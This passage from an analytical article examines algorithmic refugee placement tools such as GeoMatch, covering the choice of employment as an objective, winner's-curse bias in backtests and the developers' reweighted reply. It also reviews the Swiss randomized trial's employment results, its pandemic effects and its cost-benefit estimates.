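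The jobs refugees get may not lead to better ones either. The same researchers studied 336 households of recently arrived Afghans in St. Louis and Portland, Oregon, and found that 73% of working household heads had jobs with little or no room to advance. They blame this partly on the resettlement programme, which pushes people into work before anyone has assessed their qualifications. A teacher or electrician who takes a warehouse job in the second month may have little time left for English classes or a licensing exam.

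Refugees' incomes do improve with time. A federal study covering 2005 to 2019 found that after ten years in the country, their incomes were close to those of the population as a whole. This finding does not show whether getting a job early helps refugees reach that level.

For a placement tool, low wages matter most if they change which town is best. If refugees' jobs paid equally badly everywhere, adding wages to the objective would change few placements, because the towns where a family was most likely to find work would also be those where it could expect to earn the most. But if one town has a meat-packing plant that hires newcomers within weeks, and another has a college and a hospital that hire more slowly but pay more, maximizing jobs at 90 days would favour the first town and could leave many families poorer. National poverty rates can't show which situation is more common. That would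 take earnings records for refugees in each town, which the agencies did not have.

### Broader measures and what they would require

Researchers have defined integration much more broadly than having a job. An influential framework by Ager and Strang (2008), *Understanding Integration*, has ten domains. Four are employment, housing, education and health. Three more concern relationships with people of one's own background, with other communities, and with public institutions. The last three are language and cultural knowledge, safety and stability, and rights and citizenship.

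The framework describes what to look at but does not produce the score that an optimizer needs. The Immigration Policy Lab, which developed GeoMatch, also has an integration index that produces one. Harder, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Multidimensional measure of immigrant integration*. The short version has 12 questions, two for each of six dimensions: psychological, economic, political, social, linguistic and navigational. The last covers practical matters such as knowing how to see a doctor. The index weights the dimensions equally and combines the answers into one number between 0 and 1.

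A tool could in principle maximize that number, but equal weights are a value judgement. They count a given improvement in political understanding as much as the same improvement in a family's finances, and a family that can't pay its rent might well care more about its finances.

Training a model on the index would also require a lot of data. Someone would have to survey refugees in every location the same length of time after arrival, in their own languages, including those who had moved away. Many would not reply, and some might overstate how well they were doing to an agency they depended on. HIAS had little training data even though the government required agencies to track employment, and a voluntary survey would have left it with less. The Annual Survey of Refugees is little help, because it doesn't follow the same households over time and covers only refugees' first five years in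 the country.

Some broad measures would make bad objectives even with perfect data. The Washington University researchers use an index of deprivation in living standards, education, health, economic security and housing, and class a household as poor if it falls short in at least two of these areas. By this measure, 65% of recent refugees were poor in 2020 and just under 60% in 2022. A household counts as deprived in education if any member aged 19 or over lacks the equivalent of a high-school diploma. A family with a grandmother who left school at twelve would therefore count as deprived in education in every American town, which is useful to know when planning services but doesn't help in choosing where to place the family.

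The State Department's own list of desired outcomes included safe and affordable housing, access to health care and enrolling children in school within 30 days. If nearly every family gets these things wherever it goes, the scores hardly differ between towns and the optimizer has little basis for choosing between them. Such outcomes make more sense as minimum standards that every placement must meet, which is how Annie treats interpreters.

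Researchers could use a broad index to check a tool without the thousands of answers per canton needed to train one. Because the Swiss trial assigned cases at random to algorithmic or ordinary recommendations, asking a sample from each group the 12 questions could have revealed any large effect on friendships or language. The trial tracked employment, moves between cantons and departures from the register, but not wellbeing.

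### The case for employment

Trapp and colleagues, who helped build these tools, point out that integration has no generally accepted definition and that employment is only part of it. They defend maximizing employment as reasonable, given the data they had and the evidence that the first placement affects employment, and through it welfare, for the rest of a refugee's life.

Employment is a practical outcome to measure. The Swiss authorities could follow all but about 2.5% of the adults in the trial for three years, because employers supplied the information and no refugee had to fill in a form. A month in a reported job also means much the same in Zurich as in a mountain canton. Answers to a question about feeling at home are harder to compare, since an Afghan and a Turkish speaker may understand the question differently.

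Ahani and colleagues cite Ager and Strang's view that a job also gives refugees independence, self-esteem, and chances to meet local people and practise the language. If so, a tool that maximizes employment will improve some outcomes it doesn't measure. Refugees themselves seem to value work too. WashU Brown School's *Refugees define success on their own terms, study finds* describes research with 36 adults from Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who wanted jobs and self-sufficiency but also spoke of dignity, supporting relatives and contributing to their communities. The study was too small to show how most refugees would rank these aims.

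Perhaps the best argument for maximizing employment is that SEM ordinarily assigns free cases almost at random, so a tool that considers only work would not make other parts of life worse on average, unless the cantons where a person is most likely to find a job tend to be worse for that person in other ways. The argument is weaker in the United States, where staff already consider other needs and might give them less weight if a tool steered them towards jobs.

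## Testing the promised gains on past data

Before officers placed any refugees with these tools, the developers ran backtests, which estimated how many more refugees would have found work if officers had used the tools in earlier years. The published gains were large, but a dispute that began in 2026 concerns whether backtests of this design can show a gain at all.

### The early backtests

In their 2018 test, Bansak and colleagues trained their models on earlier arrivals in each country, then had the algorithm reassign the free cases among the most recent arrivals. Each location received as many cases as it had in reality. The American test covered 919 refugees who arrived in the third quarter of 2016. Of these, 34% had a job at 90 days, and the models predicted 48% under the algorithm's placements, a gain of about 41%. The Swiss test covered 888 refugees who arrived in 2013. At the end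 of their third calendar year, 15% had a job, and the models predicted 26% under the algorithm's placements, a gain of about 73%.

Trapp and colleagues ran a similar test on the 498 working-age refugees in HIAS's free cases from fiscal 2017. They tried 30 combinations of capacities and rules and reported gains of 22% to 38%. This range excludes the scenarios that required families at each affiliate to average at least three people, a requirement that made the problem unsolvable or left dozens of families without a place. The range also covers only their LASSO regression model; results for their other model, boosted trees, are in an appendix.

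| Scenario | Gain with LASSO | Gain with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Actual capacity, compatibility rules on | 32% | 22% |
| 10% more capacity, compatibility rules off | 38% | 25% |
| Actual capacity, compatibility rules on, families averaging at least 2.5 people at each affiliate | 22% | 10% |

The two models predicted who would find work about equally well, but the gain from boosted trees was a third to a half smaller than the gain from LASSO. The gains in both columns are also calculated as if HIAS could place a whole year's refugees at once. When Trapp and colleagues placed them in weekly batches, the LASSO gain in the first scenario fell from 32% to 16%, partly because small weekly capacities left many families unplaced.

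### The same model chose and graded the placements

Past records can't show how a refugee would have fared in a place that the algorithm chose but officers did not. Both teams instead used the model's prediction, the same number that had led the algorithm to choose that place. In the 2018 American test, the 34% employment rate is based on jobs that people actually had, while the 48% is an average of predictions.

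The Immigration Policy Lab compared its method to backtesting an investment strategy. But an investor can look up the past price of every share, including those the firm didn't buy, while a refugee's outcome is known only for the place they were sent.

### The winner's curse

An optimizer tends to pick options whose value the model has overestimated, which is known as the winner's curse. Take two refugees and two towns with one slot each. In truth, each refugee has a 0.30 chance of finding work in either town, so placement makes no difference. The model's predictions are slightly off:

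| | Predicted chance in town A | Predicted chance in town B |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Refugee 2 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The four predictions average 0.30, so the model is right overall. The optimizer sends refugee 1 to A and refugee 2 to B, for a predicted total of 0.72 jobs. The true total is 0.60 under any assignment. A backtest using the same predictions would show a 20% gain that doesn't exist.

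If the errors had gone the other way, the optimizer would have swapped the refugees and the predicted total would again have been 0.72. So even if errors cancel out across all the predictions, they don't cancel out across the ones the optimizer chooses.

The overestimate grows with the number of places to choose from. If several options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 43 by about 2.2. Quotas reduce the overestimate somewhat, because not everyone can go to the place with their highest estimate.

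The same thing can happen when officials choose between real programmes. MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* (2024) describes JOBSTART, a job-training programme that researchers tested in 13 American cities in the 1980s. It did little in 12 of them, but in San Jose participants later earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers. The Department of Labor then tried the programme in 12 other cities and did not get the same result, so the gains in San Jose may just have been luck.

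The HIAS data show signs of the problem too. Trapp and colleagues found that their LASSO model was accurate for most refugees but overestimated the chances of those with very high predictions. They attributed this mainly to the way the model used national economic data for affiliates with few past refugees. Whatever their cause, these overestimates matter because an optimizer tends to select placements with high predictions.

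### A simulated world where placement cannot matter

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how large the error could get. They simulated refugees whose ages, education, origins and other traits occurred in the same proportions as in the American data of 2018, and 43 locations of realistic sizes. They then set each person's chance of finding work with a formula:

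chance of work = ½ × (effect of the person's traits) + ½ × (effect of the location)

A good location helps everyone equally under this formula. Every location has to fill its slots, so the two effects add up to the same total however the optimizer assigns people, and any overall gain in a backtest must be false.

Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used an optimizer to place 1,000 others, and scored the placements with the same models, as the original backtests had done. They repeated this 250 times. The backtest showed false gains of around 60% with boosted trees, the type of model used in 2018, and smaller false gains with LASSO and honest random forests. The ranking of the three model types changed in other versions of the simulation, so it is no reason to prefer LASSO.

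The simulation shows that this kind of backtest can produce a gain as large as the published ones when the true gain is zero. The false gain was larger than the 41% from the real American backtest, so the simulation can't be an exact copy of the real setting, and subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the true gain.

Researchers studying refugee placement were following common practice. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that used a model to improve decisions and reported the benefit. In 53 of them, the reported benefit depended on a model's predictions of what would have happened, and 35 of those evaluated the decisions with the same model that had made them.

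### Why the usual safeguards fail

Researchers who use such backtests often point out that their model is accurate, that past assignments were random, or that they used separate data to choose assignments and to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues prove that all three can be true even when the entire gain reported by the backtest is false.

Their proof uses an example with two towns, simplified here with invented numbers. Nearly all past refugees went to town B and only a few to town A. Refugees with weak qualifications are 20 percentage points less likely than average to find work in either town. The model estimates this correctly for B, where it has plenty of data. It has little data for A, and like most modern models it uses regularization (such as the LASSO penalty), which pulls estimates based on little data towards zero or the average. It therefore predicts a disadvantage of only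 10 points in A.

Weakly qualified refugees now appear to gain 10 points by going to A, so the optimizer sends them there. A quota would limit the number of refugees credited with this false gain to the number of slots in A, but it wouldn't remove the error.

The model looks accurate on past records because almost all of them come from B. Random assignment ensures that the people in A resemble the people in B, but it doesn't increase the number of people in A. Training a second model on different refugees to grade the placements, known as sample splitting, would correct chance errors, since the second model would be unlikely to repeat them. But the second model would also have few refugees from A, so it would agree with the first in wrongly shrinking the disadvantage to about 10 points.

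Trapp and colleagues had tried a related check, the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 new samples from their training data, refitted the model to each, and scored the original placements with all 1,000 versions. In most scenarios the average result was within 2% of the original, and they concluded that uncertainty in the predictions had not inflated the gains. When Bastani and colleagues ran the same check in their simulation, the false gain reappeared in full with LASSO models. With boosted trees, it was smaller but still large. Resampling shows how much a result depends on which refugees happened to be in the data, but it can't detect an error that every version of the model makes.

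### Using only real outcomes

Another method, inverse probability weighting (IPW), estimates the result of the algorithm's placements without predictions. It relies only on the refugees whom officers sent, by chance, to the place the algorithm would have chosen, because the records show what happened to them there.

Big locations would dominate a simple average of these matches. If officers sent 10% of refugees to Denver and 2% to Boise, a refugee the algorithm would send to Denver is five times as likely to have really gone there as one it would send to Boise. IPW corrects for this by counting each match in Denver as 10 people and each match in Boise as 50:

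IPW estimate = (Σᵢ mᵢYᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ (Σᵢ mᵢ / πᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if officers sent refugee i to the algorithm's choice and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is 1 if the refugee found work and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that officers would send refugee i where they did.

IPW estimates are noisy because they rely on few matches. With 40 locations of equal size, only about 25 of every 1,000 refugees would be matches. In the simulation, the estimates were right on average, but individual ones varied too widely to be useful.

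Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) reduces the noise by bringing the predictions back in and correcting them:

AIPW estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ [μᵢ + mᵢ(Yᵢ − μᵢ) / πᵢ]

N is the number of refugees, and μᵢ is refugee i's predicted chance of work in the place the algorithm chose. The formula takes the model's predictions and adds the model's average error among the matches, weighted as before. If the model predicted that 50% of the matches would find work and only 40% did, the estimate would fall by about 10 points. The method works if either the predictions or the placement chances are right, so it still works with biased predictions when researchers know how officers assigned people.

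Like the predictions, both methods fail if officers used relevant information missing from the data. They also assume that every place the algorithm picks had some chance of receiving the refugee, and that one refugee's job prospects don't depend on where others go. The last assumption could fail if an algorithm sent many people with the same skills to one town, where they might compete for a few jobs or help each other find work.

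### The developers' reply

Bastani and colleagues shared their critique with both teams before publishing it. The GeoMatch researchers responded in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-estimated the American gains with IPW and AIPW.

The researchers used two data sets from the same agency. The first contained the original predictions and placements from the 2018 paper, for four quarters of arrivals instead of the single quarter behind the 41% figure. Of these refugees, 33.7% had found work. The second covered all of 2016's arrivals, of whom 34.2% had found work, and its predictions came from newer models called Bayesian additive regression trees. On the second set, the researchers tested both placing everyone at once and placing cases as they arrived.

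Some versions treat all locations that received under 1% of refugees as a single place, which makes matches less rare. Others estimate each refugee's placement chances from personal traits instead of using each location's overall share. The researchers also added a variant, AIPW-local, whose weights use the share of people assigned to each location by the algorithm who actually went there.

The table gives all the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An asterisk marks an interval that extends below zero.

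| Data and placement | Version | Model's own estimate | IPW | AIPW | AIPW-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 paper, all at once | Basic | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8)* | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6)* | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| 2018 paper, all at once | Small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
| 2018 paper, all at once | Chances estimated | 13.2 | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1)* | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
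| 2018 paper, all at once | Pooled and estimated | 12.5 | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
| All of 2016, all at once | Basic | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7)* | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| All of 2016, all at once | Small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9)* | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |
| All of 2016, all at once | Chances estimated | 8.4 | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
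| All of 2016, as they arrive | Basic | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0)* | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |
| All of 2016, as they arrive | Small locations pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 12.4 (5.0 to 19.8) |
| All of 2016, as they arrive | Chances estimated | 6.8 | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |

All 30 estimates are positive, and 22 are between 8 and 15 points. The model's own figures are not consistently higher than the others, as they would tend to be if the winner's curse had badly inflated them. These results are evidence that the American algorithm would have put more refugees in work.

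The 30 positive results are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. They all come from two overlapping groups of refugees, and four of the AIPW-local results repeat others because that method ignores the estimated chances. Six intervals extend below zero. The intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, because their formula assumes each person was placed independently, although families moved together.

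Some of the differences in the table look like noise. With estimated chances, IPW gives a gain of 17.8 points for placing people as they arrive and 8.3 for placing them all at once. Placing them all at once should work better, because it uses advance knowledge of the whole year's arrivals, so its real gain is probably the larger of the two.

The 2018 estimates are too imprecise to support Bansak and colleagues' conclusion that the winner's curse did not drive the results. For the basic version of the 2018 placements, the IPW interval runs from just below zero to 28.8 points, which is more than twice what the model predicted. With an interval that wide, the model could have exaggerated the gain by several points.

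The newer models also predict smaller gains. They predict an employment rate 8.4 percentage points above the actual one, an improvement of about 25%. When people are placed as they arrive, the predicted gain is 6.8 points, or about 20%. Placing people this way is closer to how agencies work, so the 20% figure is probably a better guide than the original 41% to what the American tool's own predictions imply.

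### Does regularization help or hurt?

Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can create false gains, while Bansak and colleagues suggest that it protected their estimates by making the predictions conservative. If their models understated how much refugees differ in where they do best, the true gain could exceed the predicted one.

Regularization may pull one refugee's predicted chances in different towns closer together, in which case the model will understate the benefit of a good match. It may also pull different refugees' chances within one town closer together, most strongly where data are scarce, which would make small towns look better than they are for weak candidates. The 2018 design seems vulnerable to this second effect because it fitted a separate model for each location, however few refugees had gone there. The newer design pools the small locations, which should help.

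A Bayesian model combines the data with prior assumptions about what is likely. Bansak and colleagues also defend the newer models by arguing that, if those assumptions are reasonable, such a model's predictions should be right on average even for the placements an optimizer selects. But it is hard to tell whether the assumptions are reasonable without checking its predictions against real outcomes.

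### What the dispute settles

The simulation shows that the error can occur but doesn't establish that it did, and Bastani and colleagues say they have not proved the real algorithms ineffective. The published gains alone are therefore weak evidence of whether the tools work, because a backtest of this kind could produce similar gains either way. About 30,000 records are enough to train a convincing model but too few to check its placements precisely.

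The reply suggests that the American effect is likely positive, but its size remains very uncertain. It does not cover the Swiss figures or HIAS. The HIAS data include only 498 refugees and 20 affiliates, so IPW would probably be too noisy to check that result. Bansak and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the algorithm should ideally be tested in a randomized trial, and the Swiss trial has since provided a more direct test.

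A tool whose promised gains are false could also lower employment. In the simulation, the algorithm's placements were no worse overall than random ones, but real officers may have information that the model lacks, and the tool could replace their good placements with ones based on mistaken predictions. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that existing methods may harm some groups of arriving refugees.

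### Predicted employment is itself a proxy

These tools maximize predicted employment, though they are often described as maximizing employment itself. Predicted employment is a proxy for employment, which is in turn a proxy for a good life. More data or a randomized trial can show whether the predicted jobs appear, but not whether 90-day employment was the right objective.

Choosing a better objective can make prediction error a bigger problem. If an agency maximized wellbeing as measured by a small survey, its predictions would be less accurate than they are for employment, and the optimizer would choose more placements whose benefits were overestimated. Refugees could end up with less wellbeing than if the agency had maximized employment, even though its backtest showed a large improvement.

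One possible remedy is to change what the optimizer maximizes. Bastani and colleagues point to methods that look for gains the data support with confidence, or that penalize placements very different from past practice. These methods would rely less on doubtful predictions, but they would probably help refugees from countries that few earlier refugees came from the least, because predictions for them are the least certain.

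## The Swiss randomized trial

In September 2026, Bansak and colleagues published the first randomized trial of a placement algorithm. Unlike a backtest, the trial compares the jobs two groups of people actually had, so no model has to fill in missing results. Over three years, refugees whose canton the algorithm recommended worked about 10% more months than refugees placed by something close to the usual Swiss procedure. The margin of error is almost as large as the effect, and the result looks stronger or weaker depending on the measure and the year of placement.

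### How the trial worked

When the Immigration Policy Lab (2018) announced the trial, it expected to start that autumn and include 2,000 people. Placements began in January 2020, weeks before the pandemic reached Switzerland, and ran until June 2023. The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records, a total of 2,156 adults. More than half of the adults came from Afghanistan and about a quarter from Turkey.

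All of them had arrived as asylum seekers and had already received protection through Switzerland's fast-track procedure. They were free cases, which made up about a third of the adults in that procedure. An SEM officer checked that each case was eligible and entered it into the software, which assigned it at random to one of two groups. Because assignment came after the eligibility check, officers could not steer promising families into either group.

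In the treatment group, the officer saw the canton that GeoMatch recommended. In the comparison group, the software picked a canton at random from those with an open slot, which imitates how SEM normally places free cases. The screen looked the same in both groups, and neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation. An officer who distrusted algorithms therefore could not treat GeoMatch's recommendations differently. Stanford's ethics board waived the requirement for the refugees' consent because the trial was part of routine placement and used administrative records.

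The researchers split every quota into two identical halves so that the algorithm could not fill the best slots and leave the comparison group with the rest. Out of every 1,000 cases in either group, about 179 were due to go to Zurich and two to Appenzell Innerrhoden, the canton with the smallest share. Each group also had to spread Afghans, Turks and everyone else across the cantons in the same proportions. In practice, no canton's share differed between the groups by more than 0.8 percentage points.

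These mirrored quotas kept the algorithm from sending more people to strong labour markets, or more Afghans to the cantons where Afghans do best. It could only choose which Afghans went to which canton, for example by giving young single men the Zurich slots and sending older fathers elsewhere. Any gain in the trial comes from such choices.

Separate quotas keep the two groups from competing for slots, but their members can still compete for jobs. A refugee from the treatment group might get a restaurant job that a refugee from the comparison group would otherwise have had. The trial would then show a difference between the groups even though no more refugees were working. This probably had little effect on the results, because the 2,000 cases were spread over the whole country and more than three years. This competition could matter more if SEM used the tool for everyone.

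### The main result

Cases in the comparison group worked 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The share was 2.2 percentage points higher in the treatment group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. Over 36 months, that difference is about 24 days of employment on top of roughly eight months, and the confidence interval is equivalent to a gain of between half a day and nearly seven weeks.

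This is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned an algorithmic recommendation, whether or not the officer followed it. The estimated effect of living in the recommended canton is slightly larger, at 2.5 points.

If the algorithm made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 4.5% of the time, just under the customary 5% threshold. Using all 2,046 cases with complete records hardly changes the estimate. Counting each adult separately, instead of averaging the adults in a case, lowers it to 1.95 points and widens the interval to include zero (−0.10 to 4.01). The evidence is almost the same either way, so it matters little which side of the threshold the result falls on.

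The researchers registered a plan for the case-level analysis in March 2023, three years into the trial but before they received any employment data. The plan set the share of months in work as the main outcome, specified how to analyse it, and listed three further outcomes: ever having a job, leaving the country and moving to another canton. It did not include the comparisons between years of placement, employment in month 36, or the measures of how long jobs lasted. Researchers who choose analyses after seeing the data can pick ones that look impressive by chance, even if they act in good faith.

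This matters more than usual because the tool's developers ran the trial. Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller developed the core algorithm and, with Dominik Hangartner, also did the statistical analysis. They report no competing interests, and SEM paid the team nothing, but people who have worked on a method for years have a stake in its success. Blinding, the registered plan and the use of employers' reports leave little room for that stake to affect the main result, but they protect the unplanned analyses less. Other researchers can apply to SEM for the data, and an independent reanalysis would be useful.

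### How the verdict depends on the measure

The table shows the main outcome and several others, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Effects are in percentage points except in the last row. Every outcome after the first is about whether, or when, any adult in the case had the job in question.

| Outcome | In the plan? | Comparison group | Effect, all cases | Effect, placed 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
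| Share of months in work over three years | Yes | 22.3% | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |
| Any job within three years | Yes | 60.9% | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) | +4.8 (−0.3 to 9.8) |
| A job in month 36 | No | 47.7% | +5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) | +5.5 (0.2 to 10.8) |
| A single job lasting at least six months | No | 40.2% | +5.6 (1.5 to 9.6) | +9.6 (4.3 to 14.8) |
| An open-ended contract at three years | No | 34.7% | +4.5 (0.5 to 8.4) | +7.1 (1.8 to 12.3) |
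| Months until the first job | No | 25.3 months | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.2) | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.2) |

The two groups had almost the same employment rate during the first year. A gap then opened and was widest at the end of the third year. If SEM had judged the tool by employment at 90 days, as American agencies judge placements, it would have seen almost no effect. An American tool could still do well on that measure, since it maximizes early employment and refugees in the United States find work much sooner, but a check at 90 days can miss a benefit that takes two years to appear.

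The trial leaves it unclear whether the algorithm helped more people find any work. If the plan had made "any job within three years" the main outcome, Bansak and colleagues would have had to report the trial as inconclusive, even though the same refugees would have held the same jobs.

The effects on six-month jobs and open-ended contracts are clearer. Together, these results suggest that the algorithm mostly helped people who would have found some work anyway to find steadier work. This reading is tentative, because the interval for ever having a job also allows a gain of six points. The length of the longest job in a case, another measure of stability, was about 201 days in the comparison group and two weeks longer in the treatment group, a difference well within the margin of error.

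### What the pandemic changed

The algorithm had no detectable effect on the share of months worked by people placed in 2020 or 2021. All of the gain came from people placed in 2022 and 2023, whose share was 3.9 percentage points higher than their comparison group's.

Bansak and colleagues attribute this pattern to COVID-19. Switzerland closed shops and restaurants in March 2020 and lifted most of its remaining restrictions in February 2022. That period covered 99% of the first year after placement for people placed in 2020, 56% for those placed in 2021, and almost none of it for later arrivals. Refugees who found work were concentrated in restaurants, hotels and other face-to-face services, which the closures hit hardest. A model trained on earlier years might have predicted that a young man without qualifications was likely to find work in a canton with many hotels, even though the hotels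 had stopped hiring.

Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the conditions in which a model operates no longer match those in its training data. The regular retraining could not help quickly, because in early 2021 complete three-year results existed only for people placed by early 2018. An outcome available sooner could have allowed faster updates if it predicted the three-year result well.

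The models ranked all 26 cantons for each adult by predicted employment, and these rankings support this account. Among people placed in 2020 and 2021, those sent to their top-ranked cantons worked no more than those sent to cantons nearer the middle of their list. But among people placed later, those in higher-ranked cantons worked more.

The evidence calls for caution, however. The effect was 4.6 points larger in the later years than in the earlier ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, or 7% without adjusting for the refugees' characteristics. In the plan, written a year after the restrictions ended, the researchers warned that the pandemic could weaken the predictions but did not commit to comparing years.

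The pandemic also doesn't seem to have reduced how much refugees worked overall. The comparison group worked 22.3% of the months both in the 2022–2023 cohorts and in the trial as a whole, so the earlier cohorts must have worked about as much. COVID-19 may still have changed which cantons suited which people, but this is harder to detect than a general fall in employment.

In month 36, however, the employment gain was 5.2 points across all cases and 5.5 points for the later cohorts, which implies a gain of nearly 5 points for people placed in 2020 and 2021. They reached month 36 in 2023 or 2024, after the labour market had recovered. The algorithm may have chosen reasonable cantons for them, with the pandemic delaying the benefit. The early cohorts are too small to say so with confidence, but a delayed benefit would be less worrying than recommending the wrong places.

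A government deciding whether to adopt the tool should probably expect an effect closer to the overall figure of 2.2 points than to the 3.9-point figure that leaves out the pandemic, because another pandemic, a recession, or a war that brings refugees of a new nationality could make old records a poor guide.

### Why the backtest promised more

The Swiss backtest of 2018 predicted that the algorithm would raise employment at the end of the third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points. The closest figure from the trial is individual employment in month 36, which rose by 4.6 points from 44.8% (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.5). This is a little under half of the predicted gain, and the interval excludes 11.

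The gap looks far larger in relative terms, with a gain of 73% in the backtest and about 10% in the trial. Most of that difference arises because employment in the trial's comparison group was three times as high as in the backtest's. In the trial, the backtest's full 11-point gain would have been an increase of only about 25%.

Part of the shortfall in percentage points probably comes from the restrictions on the trial. The backtest had no quotas by origin, so it could send people of one nationality to the cantons where that nationality did best. In earlier Swiss research that Bansak and colleagues cite, refugees were more than twice as likely to work over their first five years if officials placed them on the side of the French–German language border where they spoke the language. The trial's origin quotas largely prevented gains of this kind.

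The backtest also placed a whole year's refugees at once, whereas the trial placed each case as it arrived. Splitting the quotas left the algorithm with only half of the cases and slots, which matters most in small cantons, where a group might have only a few slots. The models in the trial also used fewer personal details.

Another possible explanation is the winner's curse, in which case some of the predicted jobs were never achievable. Comparing 11 points with 4.6 cannot show how much of the gap comes from the winner's curse and how much from the restrictions.

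A better test applies the backtest's method to the placements in the trial. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the actual gain was 3.9. This is encouraging, but the interval around the actual gain is wide enough that the models could have overestimated it nearly threefold. The models also predicted a gain for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but it did not appear over three years. Changes in the economy can't be detected from a model's predictions of its own gains.

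Bansak and colleagues argue that a less restricted tool would achieve more. In their registered plan, they called any gain in the trial a "lower bound" for less restricted versions, and added that finding no gain would not mean such versions would fail. Their argument is reasonable about the quotas, because an optimizer with more options can usually find better matches. But it also meant that no result of this trial could have counted heavily against the method. Wider use could bring new problems, such as more competition for the same jobs, or refugees who differ from the mostly young men in the trial. According to J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration*, the team has planned a randomized trial with the Dutch reception agency, which could show whether the gains carry over to another country.

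### How officers and refugees responded

Officers placed 96.5% of the treatment group and 97.3% of the comparison group in the canton recommended on their screen. They were as willing to follow a random recommendation as one based on employment predictions.

The officers had little reason to overrule the recommendations. The job was familiar, since SEM's ordinary distribution software also proposes a canton for each asylum seeker and lets staff override it, according to an expert report for the Swiss Parliament (2024). The officers could not have learned from their records that a particular Afghan would struggle to find work in Uri. When they did overrule a recommendation, they often cited family ties, rules on reuniting families or medical needs.

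An officer's final say can therefore correct mistakes the officer can see, such as a recommendation that separates someone from a sister in Bern, but it doesn't protect against bad employment forecasts. If the models were ranking cantons poorly in 2020 and 2021, the people approving the placements could not have noticed. Because the trial was blinded, it also doesn't show how officers would act if they knew that the recommendations came from an algorithm designed to maximize employment. They might trust it more than they should, or overrule it more often.

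Refugees in the treatment group were about as likely as the others to move away from their first canton. The difference was 0.35 percentage points on a base of 5.4%, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.3. They were also about as likely to drop out of the register, which usually means leaving Switzerland. These figures are weak evidence of how people felt about their placements, because the law restricts moves between cantons, so someone who dislikes a canton may have to stay.

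### Whether anyone lost out

An average gain could come from a large benefit to a few people while many others do slightly worse. To check for this, Bansak and colleagues compared the share of cases in each group that worked six months or less, a year or less, and so on for every level of employment. The treatment group's share was smaller at almost every level. Among people placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4% of the treatment group had no work in three years, against 39.0% of the comparison group.

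In one statistical test, a shift this large in the treatment group's favour would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.035). A second test gave no convincing evidence that the treatment group did worse at any level. Bansak and colleagues conclude that a refugee who did not yet know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the employment prospects under the algorithm.

That conclusion is fair, but it does not mean that every refugee gained. Suppose one refugee would work 10 months under the usual procedure and 22 under the algorithm, while a second would work 20 months under the usual procedure and 11 under the algorithm. The lower figure rises from 10 to 11 and the higher one from 20 to 22, so the distribution improves throughout, even though the second refugee loses nine months of work. The trial cannot detect such losses because each person is observed in only one canton.

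Some such losses are likely, since under fixed quotas a slot given to one person is closed to another.

### What the gain is worth, and to whom

The benefit per refugee is small, but the tool costs little to run. Bansak and colleagues base their calculation on the estimate for individual adults, 1.95 percentage points, which equals 0.70 extra months of work per adult over three years. They value each extra month at CHF 1,950 to the public purse:

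| Source | CHF per month of work |
|---|---|
| Federal support that is no longer due | 1,500 |
| Social security contributions from employer and employee | 375 |
| Income tax withheld from wages | 75 |

Multiplying CHF 1,950 by 0.70 gives a benefit of about CHF 1,370 per adult, roughly 27 times the assumed running cost of CHF 50. Subtracting that cost leaves about CHF 1,300.

The ratio is uncertain, partly because the CHF 50 is an assumption. That figure also leaves out the cost of developing the tool and fitting it into SEM's work, which the researchers expect to be small per person at scale. Stanford and several foundations supported the development and the evaluation. The estimated effect is also imprecise. Over its confidence interval, the benefit before costs runs from a loss of about CHF 70 per adult to a gain of about CHF 2,800. Still, at CHF 1,950 a month, less than one extra day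 of work per adult covers the running cost.

All of these benefits go to the government. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is narrow because it leaves out what refugees gain from their extra work. Employed refugees and asylum seekers earn an average of CHF 2,932 a month before deductions, so 0.70 months of work would bring in around CHF 2,050. Refugees would keep less than that, because working households usually receive less public support.

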